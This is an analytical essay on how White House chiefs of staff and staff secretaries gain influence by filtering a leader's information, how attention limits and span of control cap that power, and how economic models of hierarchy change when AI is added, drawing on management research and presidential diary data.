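# Attention limits and span of control as a cap on an adviser's power, and what changes with an AI adviser

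## How controlling information gives an adviser power, and how attention limits it

Presidents, ministers and chief executives make most of their decisions on information that other people have gathered, sorted and written up. An adviser who controls that information, or controls who gets in to see the leader, can sway decisions without any formal right to make them. Writers on government call such an adviser a gatekeeper. A human gatekeeper tires, reads at an ordinary speed, and can get through only a small part of the information that might reach a leader. These limits may be what keeps gatekeepers' power within bounds. If so, the protection is an accident of human biology and would not hold against an AI system that did the same job.

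People of low rank can also hold this kind of power. In 1962 the sociologist David Mechanic attributed the surprising power of secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates to their access to, and control over, people, information and the physical means of getting work done. Andrew Pettigrew's *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972) followed a gatekeeper who filtered information while an organisation decided on an innovation, and explored how the uncertainty of such decisions gives a gatekeeper more room to filter. This makes sense because a leader who knows a subject well can notice what a memo leaves out, which nobody can do when the subject is new.

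### The chief of staff and the staff secretary

The White House has two jobs built around this kind of control, and former holders have described both in detail. One is the chief of staff, who runs the president's staff. *The Office of the Chief of Staff*, a briefing paper by Cohen and Walcott for incoming administrations, lists controlling the flow of people and paper into the Oval Office among the chief's tasks. The chief also advises the president, negotiates with Congress, and says no to people the president would rather not refuse in person.

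The staff secretary is less well known and handles the papers that go to the president. Tenpas and Hult, in *The Office of the Staff Secretary*, call the post the "last substantive control point before papers reach the Oval Office". According to their interviews, a policy office first drafts a paper with perhaps four or five options. The staff secretary chooses which other offices will see the draft, sets a deadline for their comments, and writes a cover note listing who recommends what. Jerry Jones, who held the job under Nixon and Ford, said the staff secretary had "almost total authority" over who received a paper. Another former holder recalled cutting a memo of six or seven pages to one six-by-nine sheet that gave the main issue, the choice to make, and where each senior official stood.

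So a person who writes none of the policy decides who comments on it, what fits on the briefing sheet and when the president gets it. Cohen and Walcott write that aides may be tempted to push their own interests when they frame the decision and describe the options. The accepted remedy is a norm that chiefs of staff and staff secretaries are supposed to act as "honest brokers" who pass on every serious view fairly. Most of the evidence that they do so comes from interviews with the brokers, who have an obvious reason to remember themselves as honest. Their accounts of how the process works, which matter more here, are easier to trust. One aide in the Carter White House recalled that Hamilton Jordan put his own man in the staff secretary's job because Jordan understood that "he would control the paper and control the presidency".

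### Why leaders accept a filter

Leaders let advisers control what they see because their own attention is limited. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. A document's readers together spend more time on it than its writer does. People remember the essay for the line "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", which the blog Conversable Economist (2015) reprints in context.

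*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's cautionary tale about a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry replaced them with line printers of much greater capacity. Apparently no one asked whether the foreign minister and the other recipients could read the extra output.

Simon thought a better design begins with what people will not have to read. *Information and Attention* quotes his test for any new computer or office in an organisation: how much information will it allow "to be withheld from the attention of other parts of the system"? The computer or office can save attention by receiving and storing material so that others don't have to, or by condensing it so that it takes less time to read. Either way, it has to take in more than it gives out. A good staff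 secretary passes this test, but a leader who relies on one to cut down on reading also lets the secretary choose what goes unread, and there is no obvious way to avoid this.

Presidents who tried to manage without a filter came to share Simon's view. Gerald Ford, who began without an effective chief of staff, later told an interviewer, "You need a filter". In an interview for Smithsonian Magazine's *How White House Chiefs of Staff Help Govern*, the journalist Chris Whipple says that Jimmy Carter found himself overwhelmed and appointed a chief of staff two and a half years into his term.

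### The argument for an attention cap

Information reaches a leader through many channels: memos, meetings, phone calls, the news. Let *coverage* be the share of all this information that one adviser has selected or reworded. The attention cap is the limit that the adviser's own time and capacity set on coverage. The argument that such a cap exists, and that it restrains gatekeepers, goes roughly like this:

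1. A gatekeeper's power over the leader's decisions grows with coverage.
2. To select or reword a piece of information, the gatekeeper must first read it or hear it.
3. Reading and listening take time, and one person has only so many working hours.
4. The information that could bear on the leader's decisions would take far more hours than that.
5. The gatekeeper cannot hand the reading to assistants without also handing them part of the choice.
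6. So coverage stays well short of complete, and some information reaches the leader without the gatekeeper ever having touched it.

Premises 3 and 5 fit what staff secretaries report. Andrew Card, a former chief of staff, said the staff secretary's job was too much work for one person, but that "you can't delegate it". Raul Yanes, who held the job in George W. Bush's second term, spent roughly 40 percent of his time clearing and checking speeches. Tenpas and Hult also describe how two deputies tried to split the incoming material into foreign and domestic, which failed almost at once because the issues overlapped. The theory of span of control, which concerns how many subordinates one person can direct, developed around the question of what a superior loses by delegating.

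Premise 2 leaves out a way of controlling information that takes little effort, and the step from 4 to 6 doesn't account for the leader also being short of time.

### Blocking is cheap and shaping takes reading

*Blocking* means keeping something from the leader. A gatekeeper can do it with little or no reading. Refusing an appointment takes one phone call and keeps out everything the visitor would have said. Phillip Brady, staff secretary to George H.W. Bush, gave the example of an office that produces a think piece of no near-term relevance while the president is busy with a Gulf War. The staff secretary does not forward it, and would need only a glance at the title to decide.

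*Shaping* means selecting, summarising or rewording information, and premise 2 holds for it. Nobody can reduce seven pages to one small sheet without understanding them. Often the adviser has to do more than read. James Cicconi, another of the elder Bush's staff secretaries, sat through contentious policy meetings and then found that the memo to the president made the participants sound as if they agreed. He would phone the official whose objection had been left out and have it put back. He could do this only because he had spent the time in the meeting.

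Blocking information takes almost no effort, but it does not give a gatekeeper unlimited power. A gatekeeper who blocks material without reading it does not know what the leader is missing, and may have held back a paper that would have helped the gatekeeper's own case. Blocking also leaves the leader short of information. The leader may then look elsewhere, or friends may find another way to reach the leader, such as through the news, which a chief of staff does not control. Cohen and Walcott write that Donald Regan guarded Ronald Reagan so closely that the president's friends had to go public to reach him.

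Blocking does most harm when it is selective, because a leader who receives forty-nine memos out of fifty has no reason to feel short of information. But to pick out the one memo that would have changed the decision, the gatekeeper has to know what is in it, or at least know its author and subject well enough to guess. This kind of selection is a form of shaping, and it takes hours. Some of it can rely on crude signs, such as who wrote the paper, so the line between blocking and shaping is not perfectly sharp. Still, the attention cap limits shaping rather than wholesale blocking, which is limited by the leader's willingness to go without information.

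### An illustrative example: a million words a day

The following hypothetical example illustrates how tightly attention limits an adviser's power. Only its reading speeds come from research. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. Brysbaert also reports older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 450 words a minute for skimming a text for ideas and 650 for scanning it to find particular words.

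Suppose that a million words arrive each day that could bear on the leader's decisions, and that the gatekeeper reads for six hours.

| Way of reading | Words a minute | Words in six hours | Share of the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual adult range | 175 | 63,000 | 6.3% |
| Average | 238 | 85,680 | 8.6% |
| Fast end of the usual adult range | 300 | 108,000 | 10.8% |
| Skimming | 450 | 162,000 | 16.2% |
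| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 234,000 | 23.4% |

At the average reading speed, the gatekeeper reads about 86,000 words and leaves more than nine-tenths of the incoming material unread. Skimming does not solve the problem. Carver's figure for skimming speed is also probably too high, since Brysbaert finds that researchers have tended to overestimate reading speeds and sees no good evidence that skimming is a separate mode of reading.

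Cicconi said that he made about 100 significant decisions a day. Carefully reading a seven-page memo for each one, at 500 words a page, would have taken almost 25 hours. Not every decision came with a long memo, but he must have based many of them on a partial reading, what he already knew, or trust in whoever wrote the memo.

The leader in this example reads for three hours a day, or about 43,000 words. The gatekeeper can read all of them beforehand and still have three hours left to reword them or look at alternatives, so coverage of the papers on the leader's desk can reach 100 percent. The original argument compared the gatekeeper's hours with everything the leader might read, but the leader reads only a small part of that. Simon's poverty of attention applies to the leader too, which makes the gatekeeper's job easier.

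Leaders also talk to people. In four hours of meetings and calls at 160 words a minute, which is within the range that Brysbaert gives for audiobooks, a leader hears about 38,000 more words. A gatekeeper who controls all of the paper and none of the talk then has coverage of about 53 percent. Counting words is a crude measure, since one remark from an old friend can matter more than a binder of papers. Monitoring an hour of talk takes an aide a full hour, because speech can't be skimmed, but a determined staff can manage it. In George H. W. Bush's White House, an aide from the chief of staff's office attended the president's meetings unless the schedule marked them as private. Brett Kavanaugh, a staff secretary to George W. Bush, described a day that ran from around 6:15 in the morning to 9:30 or 10 at night, which is long enough to cover three hours of papers and four of meetings.

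### Where the cap binds

One gatekeeper, then, can keep up with one leader, but not with all the material from which the leader's reading is drawn. Reading the whole million words would take twelve people six hours each. If the gatekeeper then spent six hours reading what those twelve sent up, each of them could forward about 7,000 words, roughly a twelfth of what they had read. The gatekeeper would be choosing from what they had selected, much as the leader chooses from what the gatekeeper selects.

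Under Barack Obama, the White House correspondence office received about 100,000 emails and 10,000 paper letters a day. Staff, interns and volunteers marked several hundred messages as samples, and the office's director picked ten to send to the staff secretary for the president's nightly briefing book. The staff secretary could have dropped a letter from the ten, but had no practical way of knowing what the other 110,000 messages contained.

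The gatekeeper also cannot keep up with what everyone else reads before talking to the leader. If twenty officials and friends talk to the leader, and each reads for three hours a day, together they read about 857,000 words a day, ten times what the gatekeeper can read. Some of them will read the same material, but that overlap would have to cut the total by nine-tenths before one person could cover it. A treasury secretary who objects in a meeting is drawing on treasury papers. The gatekeeper may have written the memo under discussion and may even be in the room, but has not shaped what the treasury secretary knows.

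Jones's method as staff secretary depended on this. He sent each promising idea to its "natural enemies", the offices most likely to oppose it, so that the president would hear the best case against it. The method works only if those offices have their own information. The political scientist Karl Deutsch made a related point in a 1971 reply to Simon. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch argued that organisations need to hold some information in more than one place, so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate what matters. This duplication is wasteful by Simon's standard, but an honest treasury briefing that repeats half of what the leader has already read may also contain the fact that the gatekeeper left out.

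Limited attention therefore caps an adviser's power before information reaches the leader's desk, if it does so at all. There is serious doubt that it does, because information also gets past gatekeepers for reasons unrelated to how much time they have. Some national security papers in the elder Bush's White House went to the president without passing through the staff secretary because they were too confidential to circulate. Whipple holds that a chief of staff can do almost nothing without the president's backing. A chief may also not want to be a gatekeeper. McGraw, Wegmann and Leary (2026), in *Inside Stephen Miller’s Frenetic First Week as White House Chief of Staff*, report that Miller, Donald Trump's new chief, has told associates he does not plan to limit access to the president or filter the ideas that people pitch to him.

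When information reaches a leader despite the gatekeeper, the gatekeeper may have run out of time to read it, or the leader, a rival or an office routine may have kept another channel open.

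## Span of control: the theory and the organisational data

A gatekeeper who runs out of hours can hire deputies. How much they raise the attention cap depends on how many people the gatekeeper can direct and how faithfully those people do what the gatekeeper wants. Management writers have argued about the first question since at least the 1930s. They call the number of people who report directly to one superior the *span of control*. Economists took up the second question in the 1960s. Almost all of this work is about supervising people such as soldiers, teachers and factory workers, so it needs some adapting before it applies to people who sort a leader's papers.

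### Graicunas's count of relationships

V. A. Graicunas, a Lithuanian management consultant based in Paris, published the best-known argument for narrow spans in 1933, and Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted it in *Papers on the Science of Administration*. Experienced people already believed in narrow spans. Graicunas quotes the British general Sir Ian Hamilton, who thought the average human brain could handle between three and six other brains. Graicunas set out to supply the theory that this belief lacked.

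He began with a supervisor, Tom, who has two subordinates, Dick and Harry. Tom deals with each of them separately, which makes two relationships. Tom also has to keep in mind what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick, which makes two more. Each subordinate also behaves differently when the other is in the room, which adds another two, so Tom has six relationships to manage.

For *n* subordinates the count goes as follows:

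- Tom has one direct relationship with each subordinate, which gives *n*.
- Each subordinate has a view of each of the others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) cross relationships.
- Each subordinate can also meet Tom in the company of any combination of the others. The other *n* − 1 people form 2ⁿ/2 combinations, but one of these is the empty combination, in which the subordinate is alone with Tom, and the first line already includes it. This leaves *n*(2ⁿ/2 − 1) group relationships.

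The three add up to *n*(2ⁿ/2 + *n* − 1). Graicunas also gave a lower count, in which Dick and Harry's views of each other make one relationship instead of two and each group counts once, regardless of its size.

| Subordinates | Direct | Cross | Group | Total | Total on the lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 75 | 100 | 41 |
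| 6 | 6 | 30 | 186 | 222 | 78 |

Adding a fifth subordinate increases the number of relationships a superior has to manage from 44 to 100. Graicunas concluded that a superior should have at most five subordinates, and most probably only four.

Graicunas reached that number by assuming, not by deriving from his formula, that one supervisor can watch at most 12 cross relationships and 28 group relationships. These are exactly the figures for four subordinates. Five subordinates bring 20 and 75, so even his own outer limit of five exceeds the assumed maximum. His only support for such a limit was an analogy with memory, since most people can repeat back no more than about six digits. The result also depends on how relationships are counted. Five subordinates create fewer relationships on the lower count than four do on the higher count, and he chose the higher count because it seemed safest.

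A more serious problem is that Graicunas counted every possible relationship, whether or not it ever needs the manager's attention. Nelson (1966), in *Management Theory and the Economic Size of Organizations*, gives the example of a life insurance company where the actuary, the controller and the agency director all report to the same executive, but the actuary may deal with the controller far more often than with the agency director. The formula omits how often each relationship needs attention and how much it needs each time, though a manager's load depends on both.

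Graicunas saw part of this himself and made an exception for routine work, in which subordinates have little to do with each other. He also pointed out that the general commanding a British infantry division in the First World War had six direct subordinates, three of whom led brigades with no regular dealings among themselves. Lyndall Urwick, who had helped him with the paper, later wrote the exception into the rule. In Urwick's version, which Nelson quotes, no superior can directly supervise more than five or six subordinates "whose work interlocks".

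Urwick's version is a rule of thumb, but it fits the staff secretary's office rather well. The two deputies who tried to divide the papers there soon found that their work interlocked. Most papers reach a president because they touch several departments at once, so a gatekeeper's deputies are probably closer to Urwick's difficult case than to Graicunas's brigades.

### Why narrow spans add layers

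Herbert Simon attacked the principle of narrow spans of control 25 years before his essay on attention. In *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), he complained that the accepted principles of management resembled proverbs, which tend to come in contradictory pairs. The advice to keep spans narrow conflicts with the equally plausible advice to keep the number of levels small.

He illustrated the conflict with two proposals for reorganising a small health department. In the first, all eleven employees report to an overloaded health officer, and the remedy is to appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse. In the second, those two posts already exist and cause delay, and the remedy is to abolish them so that nine people report directly to the health officer. Both proposals sound sensible, but someone who knows only that spans should be narrow cannot tell when the first has gone too far.

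Narrower spans of control require more layers of management. If every manager has four subordinates, an organisation with 4,096 workers needs six layers of managers above them (4⁶ = 4,096). With eight subordinates each, it needs only four (8⁴ = 4,096). The narrow version has 1,365 managers and the wide one 585. In the narrow version, a disagreement between two workers in different branches may have to go up through six layers to reach a superior they share, and the answer then has to come back down, which Simon called red tape.

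Simon's criticism may have been unfair to Luther Gulick, the writer he mainly had in mind. Georgiou, in *A Blast at the Past*, goes through Simon's argument line by line and finds that Gulick never proposed a fixed number. Gulick wrote that the right span depends on the executive and on the work. He thought it would be wider for repetitive work in an established organisation whose staff are all in one place, and narrower for varied work in a new or scattered one. But Graicunas did propose a number, and Simon was right that nobody who recommended three, five or eleven had explained why.

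### Control loss

In 1967, the economist Oliver Williamson worked out how much control a superior loses as layers are added. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) reprints much of his argument. Williamson defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out; the rest is control loss. If the fraction is the same at every step, a chain of command with *k* steps preserves that fraction raised to the power *k*.

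Williamson took his evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one example, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the version before, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. The people in the chain were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

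Suppose that 90 percent of an intention survives each step. The table applies this to the organisation of 4,096 workers.

| Span | Layers of managers | Managers | Share of the top intention that reaches the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1,365 | 53% |
| 8 | 4 | 585 | 66% |
| 16 | 3 | 273 | 73% |

Wide spans look better here only because the calculation uses the same 90 percent for every span. A manager with eight subordinates has half as much time for each as a manager with four, and presumably gets less of what he or she wants from them. If doubling the span from four to eight cut the surviving share at each step from 90 percent to below about 85 percent, the wide organisation would do worse than the narrow one. The 90 percent is illustrative, so we can't tell from the table which span is best.

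Economists have also disputed whether losses compound. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that a superior who monitors well can correct errors along the way, so they need not build up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true of a single chain of copies, but a superior with a second source can compare the two and catch the error. Jerry Jones did something like this when he sent a proposal to the offices most likely to oppose it. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that if workers can't tell when their boss is watching, control loss doesn't limit the size of a firm. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject this, citing a mathematical refutation from 1981.

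In the earlier hypothetical, a gatekeeper who delegates would control more of the selection than one who reads alone, even with heavy control loss. The gatekeeper receives a million words a day, can read about 9 percent of them, and would need twelve readers to cover them all. If all twelve report directly and each carries out 90 percent of the gatekeeper's wishes, the gatekeeper controls roughly 90 percent of the selection. If the gatekeeper can manage only four people, each of those four can direct three readers, and losing 10 percent at each of the two steps leaves the gatekeeper with 81 percent. Even if half of the control were lost at each step, the gatekeeper would keep 25 percent, nearly three times what they could manage alone.

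On these figures, deputies greatly extend a gatekeeper's reach, even after control loss. This weakens the case for an attention cap, at least for a gatekeeper with a budget for staff. But there are two reasons to think that 90 percent is too high for this kind of work. Williamson expected some loss even when subordinates share their superior's goals exactly, and more when they don't, and deputies in a government office often have their own loyalties and ambitions. A gatekeeper who wants to slant the leader's reading also has to tell the deputies which way to slant it. A vague instruction will get lost as it is passed on, as Bartlett's stories did, while a deputy can repeat a clear one to a reporter.

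A gatekeeper with twelve deputies also gets questions from all twelve. Williamson noted that a fully occupied executive can take in information from new parts of a firm only by giving up detail about the old ones. Graicunas tried to measure this burden by counting relationships, and a later model measures it by the time it takes.

### Garicano's model of questions passed upwards

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano proposed that hierarchies exist to save experts' time. Workers meet problems of varying difficulty, solve those they can, and pass the rest up to someone who knows more. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a compact version of the model. Each worker takes on one problem per unit of time and can solve a fraction *z* of them alone. Each request for help costs the expert *h* units of time, whether or not the expert knows the answer.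 An expert with *n* workers therefore spends *n* × *h* × (1 − *z*) units of time on their requests, and has no time left when this equals one. So:

span = 1 / (*h* × share of problems passed up)

For example, if workers spend an hour on each problem and refer one in five to the expert, who needs six minutes for each request, then *h* is 0.1 and the span is 1 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50. Halving *h*, so that each request takes three minutes, doubles the span to 100. Halving the share of problems that workers refer has the same effect. If workers refer every problem, the span at six minutes a request drops to 10.

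Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details never got up to him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

In practice, halving *h*, the time per consultation, would probably not double the span, because a firm can respond by hiring less knowledgeable workers, who ask more questions. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) models this response by letting the firm choose how much its workers know. With the wages and costs from one of the paper's illustrations, halving *h* raises the span by about half, from about 3.4 workers per expert to about 5.0. The amount of knowledge the firm chooses for each worker also falls by half.

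Garicano's equation improves on Graicunas's because both of its terms could be measured. It also explains the cases that Graicunas had to treat as exceptions. Routine work allows wide spans because workers seldom need to ask about it. Interlocking work keeps spans narrow because many questions concern what somebody else is doing, which even a highly skilled worker can't settle alone.

### How wide real spans are

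The theories agree that spans should be wide where work is routine and narrow where it is varied, and the data broadly support this. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte, 2003) summarises Joan Woodward's study of more than 200 British industrial firms. The median chief executive had six direct subordinates, and some had as many as twelve. First-line supervisors in mass-production firms had 50 on average and up to 90, so a single limit on human attention could not explain the spans at both levels.

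Meier and Bohte tested Gulick's ideas statistically with data from 678 Texas school districts, all with more than 500 students, over the four school years from 1994 to 1997. They measured span as a ratio of headcounts. The average district had 13.8 teachers for each school administrator, with a range from 3 to 30.5, but only 2.4 school administrators for each central office administrator. These ratios don't show exactly who reports to whom, and the second went as low as 0.2, which can hardly describe a supervisor's workload. But the measure is the same in every district, so comparisons between districts are still meaningful.

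The number of teachers per administrator was lower in districts with a more varied mix of jobs, a more diverse student body and higher teacher turnover. It was higher in districts with more staff and more experienced teachers. The last finding fits Garicano's model, since an experienced teacher has fewer questions to pass to an administrator. But one level up, districts with more experienced teachers had fewer school administrators per central administrator, which Meier and Bohte say their theory did not predict. Together, these factors accounted for about a third of the variation in the first ratio and a quarter in the second.

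They also compared spans with students' results on the state's standardised tests. Wider spans went with higher scores at both levels, after adjusting for salaries, class sizes, spending, teachers' experience, and students' race and poverty. Three more teachers per administrator went with an average score only about a third of a point higher, in a model whose typical error was almost seven points. This can't show that wide spans raise scores, because well-run districts may need fewer administrators. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that performance collapses beyond four or five subordinates.

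Spans of control at the top of American companies have widened. Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf documented the trend in job records from more than 300 large firms, and IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* reports that the chief executive's span doubled between 1986 and 2008. A chief executive's subordinates run different functions that constantly affect each other, and this is the kind of span Graicunas and Urwick most wanted to keep small. If their limit had reflected a fixed property of the human brain, large companies could not have doubled the span without obvious trouble, though they may have accepted looser supervision in return. According to the IZA summary, a wider span leaves less attention for each subordinate.

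The newest figures come from the polling company Gallup. Harter's *Span of Control* reports that American managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50 percent more than in 2013. But the median stayed at five or six. About two-thirds of managers lead fewer than ten people, while 13 percent lead 25 or more, and growth in that last group accounts for most of the past year's rise in the average. So the typical manager still has about as many subordinates as Urwick recommended, though a minority have several times more.

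Harter also reports that nearly all managers do work of their own, which takes up a median of 40 percent of their time. That leaves 60 percent for managing, which multiplies the span in Garicano's equation by 0.6. About seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback from their manager in the past week were highly engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with one in four of the rest. Harter says a useful conversation takes 15 to 30 minutes, so speaking to each employee once a week would take three to six hours for a team of 12 and roughly six to twelve and a half hours for a team of 25. A manager of 25 people could find this time, but not easily alongside other work. These findings come from surveys, and engaged employees may rate their managers' feedback more kindly. Gallup also sells management training and assessments of the kind the article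 recommends.

### Whether information technology widened spans

Spans at the top widened over the same decades in which companies adopted email, databases and mobile phones. Garicano's equation makes a connection plausible. A database widens spans by letting workers look up answers, so they settle more problems themselves and pass a smaller share up to the boss. A phone or an email account also widens spans, because it makes each request quicker and so lowers *h*, but workers then ask the boss more often and decide less themselves.

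A 2014 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, cited in Farach's *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026), found that information technology decentralises decisions while communication technology centralises them. Besides technology, IZA World of Labor lists competition between firms and better-educated workers among the reasons for flatter companies. All three changes coincided with the doubling, so we can't tell from the doubling how much each contributed.

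Early evidence on AI points the same way and has the same weakness. Farach reports that a 2025 study of more than 3,100 American public companies, by Michael Ewens and Xavier Giroud, found that companies reduced their layers of management after adopting AI. A 2023 study by Tania Babina and colleagues found that firms that invested in AI later had a smaller share of their employees at middle and senior levels. Companies have also been cutting middle managers to save money, so some of this flattening might have happened without AI.

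### AI in models of hierarchy

Several economists have put AI into models like Garicano's. They all find that sufficiently good AI widens spans of control, but they disagree about what happens before AI gets that good and whether spans have an upper limit.

Ide and Talamàs assume that a firm can use computing power to create as many AI workers as it can pay for, all equally knowledgeable. Whether human experts' spans grow depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as an ordinary worker, the best experts end up supervising it instead of the highly skilled people they used to help, and it needs their help more often than those people did. In one of their illustrations, this would cut the top expert's span from about 8.5 workers to 3.5. If the AI knows as much as a fairly good expert, the same person's span would rise to about 13.

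Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern with a different model. In their model, AI sometimes gives wrong answers that look right, and only a person who knows the subject can spot them, so the firm has someone check all its output. At first AI takes over easy tasks, and the firm needs fewer workers but as many experts as before, which narrows the span. As AI improves, the firm hires more knowledgeable workers who can check it. Those workers refer fewer problems upwards, so the span widens. The initial narrowing may be slight. With the costs in one of their illustrations and an assumed error rate of 10 percent, the span falls from about 3.4 to 3.25, then reaches 5.8 when AI can handle 80 percent of tasks.

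In Farach's model, AI can increase a manager's span of control only up to a limit. Each subordinate takes some of the manager's time, and AI reduces the routine part of it. The rest, which Farach calls the floor, goes to consequential decisions that someone has to make before anyone can see how the alternatives turn out. Farach's example is an editor who has to decide whether to run a contested story, however much of the routine writing AI has done. If the floor is a fraction *f* of the manager's time per subordinate, the span can approach 1/*f* but not exceed it. A manager who spends 30 percent of the available time on each subordinate can handle about three. If AI could remove all of this except a floor of 6 percent, the limit would be about 17, and with no floor there would be no limit. Farach chose these numbers for illustration and says that nobody has measured the floors in real firms.

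Two other papers consider how such changes would affect a whole organisation. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) treats the number of people at each level as the product of all the spans above it, so a wider span near the top multiplies the size of every level below. *The Headless Firm* (2026) suggests that AI could audit employees at times they can't predict, which by Calvo and Wellisz's argument would reduce control loss further than Williamson allowed. It still predicts smaller firms, because AI also makes it cheaper to buy services from outside.

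These models' results follow from their assumptions about AI's knowledge, errors and costs. In Ide and Talamàs's model, no firm ever puts AI both at the bottom and at the top, because an AI expert would know the answers to exactly the same problems as an AI worker. This matters more for advisers than the model's results on spans. Workers pass questions up because somebody above them knows more. Copies of a single AI model all know the same things, so the limit in Garicano's equation does not apply to them. They might still need to coordinate with each other, as the staff secretary's deputies did, and Ide and Talamàs's model leaves that out.

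### From supervising people to filtering papers

None of this research looked at people who filter information for a leader. A supervisor is responsible for everything subordinates do and has to deal with their mistakes and quarrels, while a gatekeeper who wants to influence a leader may not care what happens to most of the papers that deputies read. We therefore can't infer from real spans how many deputies a gatekeeper could use. A typical span of five or six reflects the demands of hiring, training, feedback and the manager's own work, as well as how much the manager can absorb of what subordinates report.

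Garicano's equation carries over best because it concerns only the time that questions take. Suppose the gatekeeper's twelve readers each spend an hour on a paper, and the gatekeeper needs six minutes to decide any case they bring. If the gatekeeper did nothing else, the readers could refer up to 83 percent of their papers. But a real gatekeeper also has to see the leader and read what goes into the briefing book. If that leaves a third of the day for questions, the readers can refer about 28 percent of their papers and must settle the rest themselves.

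This limits a gatekeeper who wants to shape everything. If Andrew Card was right that a staff secretary can't delegate the work, nearly every paper needs the secretary's own judgement, and the readers would have to refer far more than 28 percent. The gatekeeper would have to employ fewer readers, or leave most choices to them and accept the control loss.

A gatekeeper who cares about only one cause has a much easier task. If one paper in a hundred bears on that cause, the twelve readers can send up all of those papers and settle the rest on their merits. Deciding those cases would take a little over 1 percent of the gatekeeper's day. Reading them in full would take longer, but 1 percent of a million words is 10,000 words, or about 42 minutes at an average reading speed. The readers wouldn't even need to know what the gatekeeper planned to do with the papers. An instruction to send up anything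 about tariffs sounds innocent and is simple enough to pass on with little distortion. Attention therefore limits how many subjects a well-staffed gatekeeper can shape much more than how thoroughly the gatekeeper can shape any one of them.

The widening of spans at the top helps the leader because each direct report is a possible channel around the gatekeeper. The gain is smaller if the direct reports all get their information from the same briefing, or if the gatekeeper decides when each of them sees the leader.

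## Records of how leaders spend their time

Diaries and time logs are better evidence than an organization chart of whom leaders meet and how long they spend alone with their papers. A leader may have twelve direct reports but see only three of them in a normal week. Researchers have studied many of these records for American presidents and company chief executives.

### How the presidential diaries are made

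*Presidential Records*, from the National Archives, describes the Presidential Daily Diary as the official record of a president's travel, meetings and telephone calls. Secret Service agents, switchboard operators and staff in the residence and the Oval Office keep logs during the day, and the Archives combines them. George W. Bush's diarist, an Archives employee on loan to the White House, also used the president's schedule and notes from reporters and the president's staff, according to the George W. Bush Presidential Library. Richard Nixon's staff usually took seven days to finish a day's entry. The Nixon Library lists his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, among those who received copies, so Haldeman could check afterwards whom the president had seen.

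The political scientist Terry Sullivan helps run the White House Transition Project, a nonpartisan group that briefs incoming administrations and spent two decades collecting these diaries. *The President's Work in 100 Days* (Sullivan 2021) analyses the first 100 days of presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to George W. Bush. The diaries can also be used to check anecdotes about presidents. One popular book claimed that Lyndon Johnson, on learning that Robert Kennedy stayed up late with friends, deliberately called or met him early in the morning. Sullivan found 96 contacts between the two men while Kennedy was Johnson's attorney general, and only one was before ten in the morning.

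The diaries have gaps, though. Live Science's *What does the president do all day?* notes that entries can be vague where national security is involved and that lists of meeting attendees are sometimes incomplete. Schedules are a worse source because they routinely omit some kinds of contact. Axios' *Scoop* (2019) reports that the private schedules Donald Trump's office sent to staff typically left out one or two meetings a day, along with some morning calls from the residence. Middlebury College describes a breakdown of Ronald Reagan's schedule for 1984 that omitted his daily staff meetings. A study based on documents like these would undercount the president's time with close aides.

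### Whom presidents see

From Johnson onwards, presidents worked an average of 14.5 hours a day in their first 100 days, weekends included. Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy averaged about ten. Sullivan calls this a 32 percent increase because he divides the extra time by the 14 hours left after a ten-hour workday. Dividing it by the ten hours worked gives 45 percent. Among the later presidents, George W. Bush had the shortest average, at 12 hours, and Bill Clinton the longest, at over 17.

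These workdays include time with family and friends. Clinton's average multiplied by seven gives a 121-hour week. Clinton ordered a study of his time because he couldn't find enough time to think. The Conversation reports that a second study two years later put his week at 50 hours, with 29 percent in regular meetings, 36 percent in public events and similar duties, and 35 percent on the phone and in office work. Any statement that an adviser spent some share of "the day" with a president therefore depends heavily on which hours the speaker counted as part of the day.

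The next table gives Sullivan's breakdown of contact for the presidents since Johnson. He leaves out personal time and travel, which take up about 19 percent of the workday, so roughly 11.7 hours remain. The last column converts his percentages into minutes, which assumes they are shares of time.

| The president is | Share of contact | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Alone ("in seclusion") | 25.0% | 175 |
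| With core White House subordinates | 11.6% | 81 |
| With other White House subordinates | 14.3% | 100 |
| With executive branch subordinates | 8.9% | 62 |
| With members of the legislative branch | 24.9% | 175 |
| With members of the judicial branch | 0.4% | 3 |
| With private advisers from outside | 1.4% | 10 |
| With heads of state | 1.8% | 13 |
| With the public and press | 12.0% | 84 |

That assumption may be wrong. Legislators account for nearly a quarter of the contact, yet Sullivan puts the president's work as legislative leader at only 8.8 percent of the day. Presidents discuss other matters with legislators too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the percentages partly reflect the number of contacts.

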